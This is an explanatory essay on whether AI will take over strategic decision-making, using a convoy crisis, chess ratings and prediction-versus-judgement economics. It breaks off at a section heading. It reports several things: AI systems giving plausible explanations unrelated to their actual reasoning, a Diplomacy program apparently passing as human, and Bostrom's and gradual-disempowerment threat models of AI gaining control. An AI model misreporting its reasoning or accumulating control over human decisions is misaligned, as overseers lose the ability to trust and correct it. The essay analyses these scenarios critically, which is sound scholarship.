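# Will AI take over strategic decision-making, and what keeps human judgement central?

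## What strategic decisions are and what it would mean for AI to take them over

A strategic decision settles what a state, an army or a company is trying to achieve and commits resources to that aim while rivals do the same. Examples include going to war, opening peace talks, buying a competitor and pulling out of a market. A few people at the top of an organisation usually make such decisions, helped by a larger staff who collect information and draft plans. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of that staff work. Computer programs have also played chess better than any human for about two decades. Writers on war, business and government disagree about whether AI will make strategic decisions itself.

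### Strategy and its levels

M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory in Canberra, defines strategy in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) as the "purposive calculation of the relationship between ends and means". Strategists make this calculation in pursuit of a political aim, without knowing all the facts, and while other people respond to what they do. Engineers who build a bridge also relate means to ends, but they are not doing strategy in this sense because the river does not adapt to their plans. Nor is a general who wins battles without considering what the war is for. Companies seldom have political aims, but the rest of the definition fits them. Smith also points out that the definition does not presume that strategic reasoning must be human. This is useful because defining strategy as something only people do would rule out an AI takeover of strategy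 without examining whether it could happen.

Suppose a rival state claims a strait as its own waters and has begun to turn merchant ships back. A cabinet has to decide whether to send an escorted convoy through. If it does nothing, the rival may end up controlling the strait in practice, but if it sends the convoy, the two countries' warships will meet in a narrow channel.

Military planners would sort the choices here into the three levels set out in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026). At the strategic level, a nation or group of nations determines its security objectives and deploys national resources to achieve them. Whether to contest the claim at all is a strategic decision. At the operational level, commanders plan and run campaigns within a region, deciding when the convoy sails, how many escorts go with it and which bases provide air cover. At the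 tactical level, units fight battles and engagements, and the captain of an escort decides whether to steer between a tanker and an approaching patrol boat.

The levels overlap. Doctrine and Disorder's *Pick a level any level* notes that, according to the US military's own manual, there are "no finite limits or boundaries between these levels". A captain who opens fire makes a tactical decision, but it may start the war that the cabinet meant to avoid. A machine confined to tactical work may therefore still have strategic effects.

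### The parts of a decision

The cabinet's decision has at least six parts, and different people usually do them. Analysts gather data, such as satellite photographs of the missile batteries on the shore, intercepted radio traffic, and the record of what happened to the last ships that tried. They use the data to make predictions, which are estimates of how likely it is that something is true or will happen, such as that the batteries are loaded or that the rival will fire if the convoy comes. Planners generate options, which soldiers call courses of action: sail with warships alongside, sail with ships from several allies, take the claim to an international court, or wait a month. Ministers then exercise judgement, which means deciding which outcomes matter, how much they matter, and what to do when the evidence does not settle the question. Authorisation is an order that others must obey,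 given by somebody with the right to give it. The last part is action, when the ships sail and their captains deal with whatever they meet.

Some invented numbers show why prediction and judgement are separate. Suppose the analysts put the chance that the rival lets the convoy pass at 80%, the chance that it harasses the ships at 15% and the chance that it fires at 5%. Each minister gives every outcome a payoff, a number for how good or bad it is to the person deciding, with staying in port at zero. One minister scores free passage at +10, harassment at −5 and shooting at −100. Sending the convoy is then worth

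(0.80 × 10) − (0.15 × 5) − (0.05 × 100) = +2.25

and this minister votes to sail. A colleague agrees with every figure except the last, scores shooting at −200, arrives at −2.75 and votes to stay in port. The two have no quarrel about the facts. Better prediction could still end their disagreement, but only by moving the estimate far enough. With harassment held at 15%, they vote differently whenever the chance of shooting lies between about 3.7% and 7%, and alike outside that band.

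The 5% estimate may be unreliable. If it rests on two incidents under an earlier government, one analyst may say 2% and another 20%, and the cabinet can't calculate which of them is right. It has to choose between acting on a middle figure, waiting for more evidence, and taking whichever option does least harm if the estimate is wrong. That choice is also judgement, although economists who write about AI often use the word only for weighing outcomes. The chance of shooting, unlike the chance of rain, also depends on what the cabinet does. The rival is estimating what the cabinet will do, and may change its plans if the cabinet adds two more escorts or publicly promises to sail on Thursday.

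NATO doctrine sets out a sequence in which the staff analyse the mission, develop courses of action, test and compare them, and the commander picks one. In practice the steps feed back into one another, because what ministers care about determines which photographs the analysts ask for. This feedback lends some support to Smith's claim that AI differs from earlier military technology in working directly on the thinking behind strategy. A system that drafts the options can affect how people understand their own purposes, even if nobody asked it about them.

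### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means passing part or all of a decision to another person or a machine. Cabinets have always delegated to people. They use rules of engagement, the directives on when a force may shoot, to give an admiral part of the convoy decision weeks before the ships leave port. Delegation to AI can cover anything from a small part of a decision to all of it.

| Degree of delegation | What the AI system does | What the cabinet still does |
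|---|---|---|
| Supplies facts | Finds the missile batteries in satellite images and estimates the chance that they will fire | Thinks up the options, weighs them and chooses |
| Ranks options | Lists five responses to the rival's claim, ordered by a score | Picks from the list or adds to it |
| Recommends one | Advises sending the convoy on Thursday with four escorts | Accepts or refuses |
| Acts unless vetoed | Will issue the sailing order at noon | Has until noon to stop it |
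| Decides alone | Issues the order and directs the response to whatever the rival does | Learns of it afterwards |

The largest step may be the one from supplying facts to ranking options, though it looks small. To rank options, a system needs a score that implicitly sets how many lost ships an open strait is worth. Unless the ministers supply that weighting themselves, it comes from the designers or from patterns in past decisions, and the ministers no longer make part of the judgement, even though they still feel that they are choosing.

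Soldiers have terms for the difference between a machine that recommends and one that acts unless vetoed. A human "in the loop" has to approve before the machine acts. A human "on the loop" sets objectives and limits beforehand and steps in when needed, according to a Small Wars Journal essay on war between highly automated armies.

Degree and level vary separately, so a military can delegate a lot of tactical work and very little strategy. The US armed forces' Maven Smart System is a software platform that gathers intelligence on one map and helps people act on it. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the platform can propose and rank the aircraft or other forces available for a strike, and a person then gives the order. The platform ranks options for a single target, while other people decide by other means whether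 the country should be at war.

### Two meanings of "taking over"

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Effective authority is actual influence over the outcome, whoever signs. The two can separate.

In the convoy case, the constitution gives the cabinet formal authority. Imagine that an AI system has advised the cabinet through forty earlier crises and that the ministers have followed its advice every time. The analysts who could once have produced a competing estimate have moved to other jobs, and the ministers have twenty minutes to decide. They read the recommendation and sign, with the same formal authority they had before the system existed.

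One way to locate effective authority is to ask what the cabinet would have done if the system had recommended the opposite. If the ministers would have approved that too, they have very little influence over the decision. This is hard to test in real governments, because ministers who checked the advice thoroughly and agreed with it leave the same record as ministers who never read it. Cases where the advice was bad, or where an experimenter varied it, are much more informative.

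"AI takes over strategic decisions" can therefore mean two things. A government or a board might give a machine formal authority, which would need a law or a standing order, and people would probably notice. Or effective authority might gradually shift to machines, even if nobody chooses this, while ministers, generals and directors keep their titles. Another essay in Small Wars Journal describes something close to this gradual shift in the US defence department, where AI systems increasingly determine which data count, which patterns get priority and how options reach commanders.

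Human staffs have long had some power to shape leaders' decisions. An official who chooses which three options a minister sees has already made much of the decision. So AI shaping the options does not by itself show that anything new has happened. It matters more whether the minister can still question the options, and whether anyone in the ministry could draw up others.

### How far AI has entered strategic work by late 2026

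NATO has its own version of Maven, also built by the American company Palantir. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre reports in *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) that the system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. It connects the alliance's command and control systems, which commanders use to track and direct their forces, and it can run AI models from several companies, including France's Mistral. It is cleared for real missions on NATO's classified network as well as for exercises. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that users received more than 50 applications built on the system during 2025. In one large exercise in 2026, it automated the scripting of events and the opposing side's responses.

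The phrase "full technical operational capability" describes what the software can do and where people may use it, but not how much it changes decisions. Everyone in NATO's operations command now has access. Yet in *Melting the frozen middle* (2026), the colonel in charge of the rollout complained to Forces News about a "frozen middle" of officers of his own rank who would rather stick with PowerPoint. He thought the generals and admirals were already persuaded.

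US use follows a similar pattern, with larger numbers. CSIS estimates that the US system has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 using Palantir's own growth figure. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October 2026. But people familiar with the programme cautioned in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) that the Pentagon had disclosed very little about progress beyond fragmented deployments.

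Further up, among the staff who prepare papers for senior leaders, the change is harder to find. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, writes as a civilian strategic planner at the Pentagon. Action officers are the staff who do the bureaucracy's daily work, and in Canter's account their duties are essentially those of 1996 or 1956: they make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate between offices. Canter divides the work into five stages and would automate them unevenly:

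- Somebody sets a requirement. Software can start the predictable, recurring tasks, but a person should own each one.
- An office assigns the work. Here Canter expects an AI tool to outperform people consistently, because it can read every organisation chart and regulation.
- An officer analyses the problem. Canter thinks this the riskiest stage to automate, since staff may end up unable to explain a conclusion except by pasting in a model's text.
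- The officer produces a deliverable, such as a decision brief. AI can save time on the drafting.
- Somebody follows the decision through. Software can chase updates and compile reports, but it "can't force people to care".

Canter describes a failed project to merge two streams of reporting into a new decision support tool. An official signed the order days before leaving and named no point of contact, the task went to the wrong offices for weeks, and the tool depended on infrastructure that did not exist. Canter thinks that automation would have improved the routing and some of the analysis, but that the project would still have failed.

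Canter's account seems to conflict with American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), in which a researcher who ran experiments at Marine Corps University reports that even basic language models (programs trained on text that write and answer questions) speed up staff estimates and add options to a plan. The researcher took such results to point to the end of traditional staff roles. Both accounts may be right, because the experiments show what a willing staff can do with a tool, while Canter describes an institution with separate classified networks, old procedures and little guidance on using one. Canter is also only one observer of a very large institution. Still, the evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI has spread widely through data gathering, prediction and the drafting of options, mostly at the operational and tactical levels, while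 formal authority over strategy has stayed with people. It is far less clear how much effective authority has moved, since user counts don't measure this.

A program that spots missile launchers in photographs, a language model that drafts courses of action and a program that searches through chess moves are all called "AI" but have little else in common. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military AI into decision support, weapons that select or pursue targets, tools for logistics and missions, and office software. They argue that a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. Computerised decision support dates back to the 1970s, when it ran on hand-built decision trees. Smith deliberately uses "AI" broadly, for any machine-based system that draws inferences and produces outputs useful to strategy, which suits a question about where strategy might be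 heading. Weighing evidence requires narrower terms, because a chess program's record may be no guide to how a language model would advise the cabinet on its convoy.

### Four positions and three questions

Some expect AI to take over strategy as it took over chess, and human decision-makers to become a handicap to their own side. Others, including Smith, expect judgement to matter more as machine intelligence becomes abundant. Economists who take this view argue that human judgement becomes more valuable when prediction is easy to obtain. Sceptics of both views reply that strategy has no agreed rules for a machine to master, because rivals fight over which moves are allowed, who is playing and what counts as winning. Still others hold that someone must answer for the decision, which a machine cannot do however good it becomes.

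These positions differ on what AI's success at chess and other games shows about war, politics and business. They also differ on how well AI performs when it isn't given rules and a score, and on whether people who keep the final say are still making the decisions.

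## The case that AI will absorb strategy as it absorbed chess

People who expect AI to take over strategy usually reason from games. No single author sets out the whole argument, but its parts recur in writing on war and on the risks of AI, and they fit together like this:

1. Skills that people once said needed human intuition have passed to machines.
2. Strategy is a harder contest of the same kind. It has more players, more possible moves and more hidden information than chess, but a strategist still chooses actions against opponents in order to win.
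3. Whoever refuses the better strategist loses to whoever accepts it.
4. So strategy will pass to machines.

AI could take over strategic decisions even if nobody wanted it to. A government that disliked the idea could still hand over its decisions because it feared a rival that had already done so.

The claim about intuition is the easiest to check. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a rematch that *Newsweek* called "the brain's last stand". In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI* (2026), Kasparov describes himself as the first knowledge worker to lose a job to a machine in the AI era. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a program has now mastered even Stratego, in which neither player can see what the other's pieces are. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that the program, Ataraxos,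 beat a four-time world champion by 15 games to 1, with four draws.

The claim is true of games, but it is weaker as a forecast of which skills AI will take over next, because all these games have fixed rules and a clear result that a program can learn from. Ataraxos learned by playing 163 million games against itself, while a general staff has a few dozen relevant wars to study, most of them involving weapons that nobody uses any more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats strategic competence as separate from skill at technical problems: it involves anticipating how other agents will respond, allocating resources, revising plans and adapting when the first actions fail. On this account, anyone who predicts that a system will keep outwitting human opposition has to explain why it would have those abilities.

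### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Writers on AI risk use chess to explain how people can know anything about a mind more capable than their own. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as clever as the character to write down what the character would do.

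*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a player stronger than themselves, but they could still predict that it would steer the game towards a win.

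A thought experiment in the same entry shows how this differs from mere ignorance. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns you assign a probability to every legal move, and that a second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is then the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realised, and you should expect a worse result than you did before it, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

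In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an everyday example of predicting an outcome without predicting the steps. When a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict a single turn, because you know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, knows the streets and plans well enough to get you there. Similarly, Yudkowsky can predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster because Kasparov's goal is plain "within the confines of the chess board". One reader replied under the essay that a thermostat has the same property, since we can predict next week's room temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The reply seems right, and it shows that such predictions need a known target and a process able to keep correcting towards it, with great intelligence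 mattering only when the target is hard to reach.

Chess also puts a number on how safe the prediction is. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where Ra and Rb are the two ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies the odds by ten. If A is 800 points ahead,

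E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2)) = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99

Over a hundred games A can expect about 99 points. The remaining point could come from one loss or from two draws.

Yudkowsky returned to chess in 2025 with a short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, a small-town player, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting international master. A neighbour looks up the master's minimum rating, 2400, and tells him that, by the rating formula, he would need to be at 2330 to have that chance. Humman replies that a single number can't capture anyone's play, and that players in the "top tier" have different strengths, so none is simply better than another. He loses, learns nothing, and proposes that he and the master play as a team. The neighbour explains that the master would gain nothing from his help, because putting a chess question to Humman in words would take longer than answering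 it. Yudkowsky is criticising the belief that humans occupy the top tier of intelligence, so that a machine could be faster or know more but could not make better decisions.

The gap between humans and engines is harder to measure than the formula suggests. As *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) notes, an Elo rating is valid only for the pool of players being rated. If a grandmaster has 2,800 on a list of human players and an engine has 3,600 on a list of engines, the gap isn't necessarily 800 points, because the two lists don't share a scale. The formula uses only differences, so adding 500 points to every engine would change the gap between the lists but leave every forecast within the engine list unchanged. Engines are certainly much stronger than people, but comparing two separate lists can't show by how much, and strategists have no rating list at all.

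### Whether strategy is the same kind of contest

Elo ratings predict chess results well because those results are mostly transitive: if player A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. If one player always plays rock, another paper and a third scissors, and they meet equally often, they end up with equal ratings, and the formula forecasts 0.5 for games whose results are certain. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that each player's rating still converges in such cases, but to a value that depends on who plays whom. If the rock player mostly faces scissors, rock will get a high rating. A state that has fought only one sort of enemy may have a reputation for strategic skill for the same reason.

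A machine can surpass every human at strategy if strategists can be ranked from weakest to strongest. But if strategy is mostly a matter of matchups, where each approach beats some and loses to others, then "the better strategist" means much less, and an adviser's record against one rival is little guide to how it will do against the next.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offer the best evidence on how common ladders are. They studied nine two-player games and found a shape like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles at that level. Weak-to-middling play contains enormous numbers of cycles. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Towards the top the cycles thin out, so results between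 very strong players depend mainly on skill and hardly at all on style.

This supports the absorption argument if strategy has the same structure. A machine near the top would then beat every opponent, and a general's distinctive style would offer no protection. But Czarnecki and colleagues set out to explain what games that people find interesting have in common, and part of their explanation is that people want to feel themselves improving. People have played chess for centuries but don't hold serious tournaments in pure rock-paper-scissors. Games that let players keep improving survive as tests of skill, and AI researchers then set out to master them. Nobody selected wars or markets that way. The nine games were also zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, whereas in the convoy crisis described earlier, both governments lose if shooting closes the strait.

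A ladder might also stop not far above the best humans. AI Impacts, a research group, uses tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball to distinguish three kinds of task. Most adults already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could only draw with them. Chess can be played far above the human level. No predictor can forecast a game of pinball without flippers. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk, so after twelve bounces an error the size of an atom is as large as the disks.

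Wars are somewhat chaotic, since a storm or a misread signal can change a campaign. Pinball is chaotic too, but players with flippers can react to each bounce without foreseeing the next twelve, and some are far better at this than others. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* similarly argues that AI could improve a good deal on human ability despite real limits on prediction. Chaos therefore seems a poor reason to think that human strategists are near the limit of possible skill, though it is a better reason to doubt long plans, whether humans or AI make them.

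Even a large advantage in skill need not bring victory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), lists "strategizing" among the abilities that could let an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, describes this as achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. Bostrom counts the ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. The absorption argument requires much less, perhaps a system that plans better than a good general staff. The guide also reports an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks Bostrom assumes too quickly that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether they might be more like an elephant and a mouse, since the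 elephant's larger brain doesn't give it control over mice.

This problem is hard to see in chess because both sides start with the same sixteen pieces. States start with different armies, coastlines and debts, so a superb strategist in a weak state may lose to a mediocre one in a strong state. Chess also limits what the stronger player can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice facing a top engine can't imagine everything it might do in the game, but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. A rival state might break the rules its opponent expects it to follow.

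Chess engines also manage without working out what an opponent is thinking, a skill that strategists have always prized. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategic studies, argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?* that language models have begun to show this skill. When Lee Sedol glanced across the board during his match with AlphaGo, he saw only the person moving the pieces for the program, which won by memory and search. Payne thinks language models are different because people use language largely to talk about one another, so a system trained on enough of it also learns a model of human minds.

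Payne tested this on a language model whose training data ended in summer 2021, months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Asked to rate the chance of an invasion on the scale British intelligence analysts use, the model answered "likely", roughly 60–79%, in nine runs out of ten. Its reasoning drew on Vladimir Putin's secrecy and sensitivity to slights, and it disputed parts of a portrait of Putin by Fiona Hill, a leading American analyst of Russia. Payne also points to Cicero, a Meta program that played the negotiation game Diplomacy online, apparently without its opponents noticing it was a machine. Cicero combined a language model with a planning engine of the kind used in board games.

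The essay is an early argument, written after GPT-4's release, and its Ukraine test is weak evidence. Ten runs of one model show that its answers were consistent, but a single invasion can't show whether its estimates are generally good. Payne also knew the outcome when choosing the question, and asking about an invasion may have influenced the model's answer. The test covered only prediction, not what anyone should have done about the danger. Payne has since run simulated crises that test models more directly. Even so, the essay removes one simple objection to the absorption argument, that machines can calculate but can't form any view of another mind. Payne did not conclude that machines should decide, and hoped that nobody was seriously proposing "to outsource geopolitical decisions to machines".

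### Plans that commanders cannot follow

If machines become better strategists, their best advice may look wrong to the people who receive it. Andrew Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an army officer, explore this possibility for the US military in *Alien Oracles* (2025). They begin with the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, when General Ulysses S. Grant proposed to leave the Union army's supply lines behind, march deep into enemy territory and attack the city from the rear. General William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and it succeeded.

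Hill and Blair expect AI to routinely put commanders in Sherman's position, for three reasons. First, advanced systems will devise strategies beyond human ability in some complex domains, because they can find patterns in vast amounts of data and learn by playing against themselves. Second, the more original a strategy is, the harder people will find it to understand. Third, the systems' explanations won't help people understand in time, because a system can give a plausible account of its reasoning that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Training officers to be more sceptical would slow their decisions. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders took longer to decide because they questioned the AI's logic.

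Commanders must then either act on advice they neither understand nor trust, or reject it and risk defeat by an enemy who accepts similar advice. If they act on it, they keep their formal authority, but the machine in effect makes the decisions.

Vicksburg is an odd example to support Hill and Blair's assumption that plans become harder to understand as they become more original. Sherman understood Grant's plan and disagreed with it, and an officer could explain it to a private in two sentences. A plan can break every rule in the manual and still be intelligible. Vicksburg is also famous because the gamble worked, and to Sherman beforehand, a reckless plan that was about to fail would have looked much the same.

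Commanders therefore face the Deep Blue problem in a harder form. If they knew that their adviser was a Deep Blue of war, they could take a baffling recommendation as a sign that it had found something they had missed. If it were closer to RandomBlue, the same recommendation would be a reason to switch it off. Chess players can tell the two apart from thousands of finished games. An army may have only a handful of campaigns to judge by, fought in different places against different enemies, and its commanders would not know the adviser personally, as Sherman knew Grant.

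Hill and Blair propose building trust in AI by checking its results instead of its explanations. They borrow from field artillery, where two people calculate the firing data independently and the guns fire only if the answers match within a tolerance. Several independently developed AI systems would study the same military problem. If they converge, the commander receives the recommendation with some reason to trust it. If they disagree, the staff can use the disagreement to decide where to look for bad data or hidden bias, much as gunners correct their aim by observing where the first shell lands.

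How much protection this gives depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose two systems each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1% of cases. Now suppose a shared flaw, such as the same misleading reports in their training data, makes both wrong in 5% of cases. Each is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but they now agree on the wrong answer in about 5.3% of cases. The commander sees the same agreement, but the risk that both systems are wrong is more than five times as high. Hill and Blair say only that the systems would "perhaps" use different algorithms or training data, and similar models can share errors even when different companies build them.

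Cross-checking has a second weakness, which matters more for the absorption argument. Most competent planners would not think of an original plan, and most competent AI systems probably wouldn't either. If one system proposes a plan as original as the Vicksburg campaign and four others propose something conventional, the decision goes to a human who, by assumption, can't judge it. The procedure would therefore tend to approve conventional plans and block brilliant ones. Cross-checking suits artillery because the physics of a shell's flight has a right answer and the gunners can fire again, but a cabinet that sends its convoy into the strait can't treat the first attempt as a trial.

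### Pressure to delegate without a better strategist

Strategy could pass to machines even if none ever masters war as Deep Blue mastered chess. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small decisions to rely on AI, without a coup by machines or a sudden jump in their abilities. In this account, firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that let AI choose investments and suppliers. States face the same pressure from other states in military affairs, economic planning and diplomacy, and decision-makers who resist relying on AI are replaced by others who accept it.

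Politicians would still pass laws, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to turn increasingly to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Expecting AI to take over a task also makes the takeover more likely, because people have less reason to spend years learning the task and employers have less reason to train them. A ministry that stops training crisis analysts because it expects software to replace them will soon need it, even if the software works poorly.

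This route doesn't require strategy to resemble chess. It depends only on the claim that whoever refuses to use AI will lose, which makes that claim the most important in the whole argument. If it is true, an AI adviser may only need to be fast and cheap to take over strategy, but otherwise governments might carry on as before even if a superhuman strategist were available.

A game with invented payoffs shows what the claim depends on. Two rival states each choose whether to keep people in charge of strategy or delegate it to AI. The table gives one state's payoffs, where *c* is the loss it can expect from its own system's mistakes.

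| This state's choice | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in charge | 3 | 1 |
| Delegate | 4 − *c* | 2 − *c* |

If the machine makes no damaging mistakes, *c* is zero and delegating is better whatever the rival does. It yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival abstains, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival delegates. Both states therefore delegate and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both abstained. They might agree to abstain, but each would find it hard to check whether the other's general staff was secretly following a machine. If *c* is greater than 1, keeping people in charge is better whatever the rival does. Competition therefore pushes states towards delegation only as long as the gain in speed or quality exceeds the damage from errors. A state whose system wins nine crises but starts an unwanted war in the tenth might end up worse off than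 if it had relied on a slow cabinet.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out how societies react. They describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, he argues, as if people would slide towards disaster without organising against it. Interest groups, political movements and open conflict changed how people used past technologies. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as something that opens a door, leaving people to decide whether to walk through it. The objection is fair against any claim that the outcome is inevitable, but it is less effective against rivalry between states, because a protest movement in one country does nothing to slow the general staff of another. Resistance can still make delegation politically harder at home, which has the same effect as raising *c*.

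The pressure probably also varies with the level of decision. A trading firm finds out within days that its software is poor, and an air defence crew finds out within seconds that it reacted too slowly, so competition can quickly weed out human control in such places. But major wars may come decades apart, and historians still argue about whether the winner had the better strategy or just more resources. Results this rare and ambiguous can do little to select between governments that delegate strategy and those that don't. However, a cabinet that believes its rival can plan in minutes may delegate its own planning out of fear, before either side has any evidence that the machines plan well.

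## The case that cheap prediction makes human judgement more valuable

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that as AI makes prediction cheaper, good data and clear judgement become more valuable in war. Their argument relies on what economists call complements, which are goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter to go with it, so butter becomes more valuable. Data and judgement complement prediction in the same way, so people should matter more in armies that rely more on AI.

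The economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay split a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, and ask what happens to the other parts when one becomes cheap. People who expect AI to take over strategy also start from machines' growing skill at mental work, but they tend to treat strategic decision-making as a single ability. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay find a precedent in military history. Engines and long-range guns automated much of the action, and digital networks later automated much of the data-gathering. Guided weapons then let smaller forces hit exact targets, but armies needed larger headquarters and better-educated staff to direct them.

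### Prediction and judgement in the convoy decision

The model behind the argument comes from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. In its simplest form, a decision-maker chooses the action *a* that gives the largest value of

Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s)

where *s* is a possible state of the world, p(s) is its probability and u(a, s) is the payoff from taking action *a* in that state. AI supplies p and human judgement supplies u. "Judgement" here has the economists' narrow sense of weighing outcomes.

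The two ministers who agreed on the facts but disagreed about the convoy fit this model. In a simpler version of their case, getting through is worth +10, holding back is worth 0, and escalation is worth −40 to one minister and −120 to the other. If p is the chance of escalation, the expected value of sending the convoy is 10 − 50p for the bolder minister and 10 − 130p for the cautious one. The bolder minister would therefore send it if p is below 0.20, and the cautious one only if p is below about 0.077. If an AI system forecasts a 0.10 chance of escalation, sending the convoy is worth +5 to the first and −3 to the second.

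A better forecast would help only the cautious minister. Suppose a system could distinguish calm weeks, when the chance of escalation is 0.02, from equally common tense weeks, when it is 0.18. The bolder minister would sail in both and so gains nothing from the system. The cautious minister would sail in calm weeks, for an expected +7.4, and hold back in tense ones, so the system is worth an average of 3.7 per decision. The cabinet therefore can't say what better prediction is worth until it knows how much its members fear escalation.

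But a perfect forecast would end the disagreement. If both ministers knew what the rival would do, both would sail when it was going to back down and stay in port when it wasn't. Whether they valued escalation at −40 or −120 would no longer matter, since both are worse than staying in port. Very good prediction can therefore make careful weighing unnecessary, at least when everyone agrees which outcomes are worse than doing nothing.

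Textbook decision theory takes payoffs as given. Agrawal and colleagues add that somebody has to work them out, which takes time. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be bluffing or determined, and that in each case sailing is equally likely to be worth +10 or −40 to the cabinet. If the cabinet hasn't worked out which, sailing is worth −15 on average, so it holds back and gets 0. A forecast of whether the rival is bluffing doesn't change that decision, because the average is −15 in either case. If the cabinet works out the payoffs but has no forecast, it sails only when sailing is worth +10 in both cases. That has a one-in-four chance, so its expected gain is 2.5. With a forecast as well, it sails whenever sailing is worth +10 in the case it actually faces, which raises the expected gain to 5. The forecast therefore adds 2.5 if the cabinet has worked out its payoffs, and nothing if it hasn't.

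Prediction and judgement aren't always complements, even in this model. Without a forecast, a decision-maker may have to think through both states, but a forecast leaves only one to consider. Prediction therefore partly replaces judgement when people can work out payoffs quickly. The model also has only one decision-maker, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, so it leaves out the rival's response.

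### Which judgement gains value

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) argues that as prediction improves, people who notice hidden costs become more valuable and people who notice hidden opportunities become less so. Suppose a cabinet is deciding whether to send ships on a passage that a rival may oppose. Without a forecast of the rival's response, the cabinet keeps the ships in port by default, and an official can change that decision only by noticing a hidden opportunity, such as the chance to win over a wavering ally with a successful passage. If a confident forecast says the rival will back down, the cabinet is already preparing to sail, and an official can change its mind only by noticing a hidden cost.

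If officials are equally good at both, better prediction raises the value of their judgement only when the possible loss is more than twice the possible gain. This condition comes from a simple model in which good and bad states are equally likely, but it fits the economists' case for strategy fairly well. In the convoy example, the possible loss is 40 and the possible gain is 10, and many decisions that risk war are probably at least as lopsided.

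The division of work between people and machines may also depend on how often a situation arises. Agrawal and colleagues speculate in their 2019 chapter that machines could handle the most common situations, because somebody has already worked out the best response. For example, if patrol boats shadow every convoy, the navy can write a standing order. Machines could also handle situations that nobody can foresee, because the best available response is a default that a machine can follow, such as "stop and report". People would handle the situations in between, which are too rare for a standing order but can be identified by a good forecast early enough for somebody to work out a response.

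This is a problem for the view that people will keep the hardest decisions because they are hard. But a default works best when nobody is trying to exploit it. If the rival learned that convoys stop whenever something unprecedented happens, it could keep stopping them by staging unprecedented events.

The boundary between human and machine work can also move. Better prediction lets people apply judgement in more situations, and each time they do, programmers get a chance to study that judgement and automate it. Because human judgement is expensive, companies and governments have a reason to look for a machine version. The complement argument shows that judgement gains value, whoever supplies it. It supports the conclusion that *human* judgement gains value only if machines can't supply that judgement, as Agrawal and colleagues assume.

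### Data and judgement as targets in war

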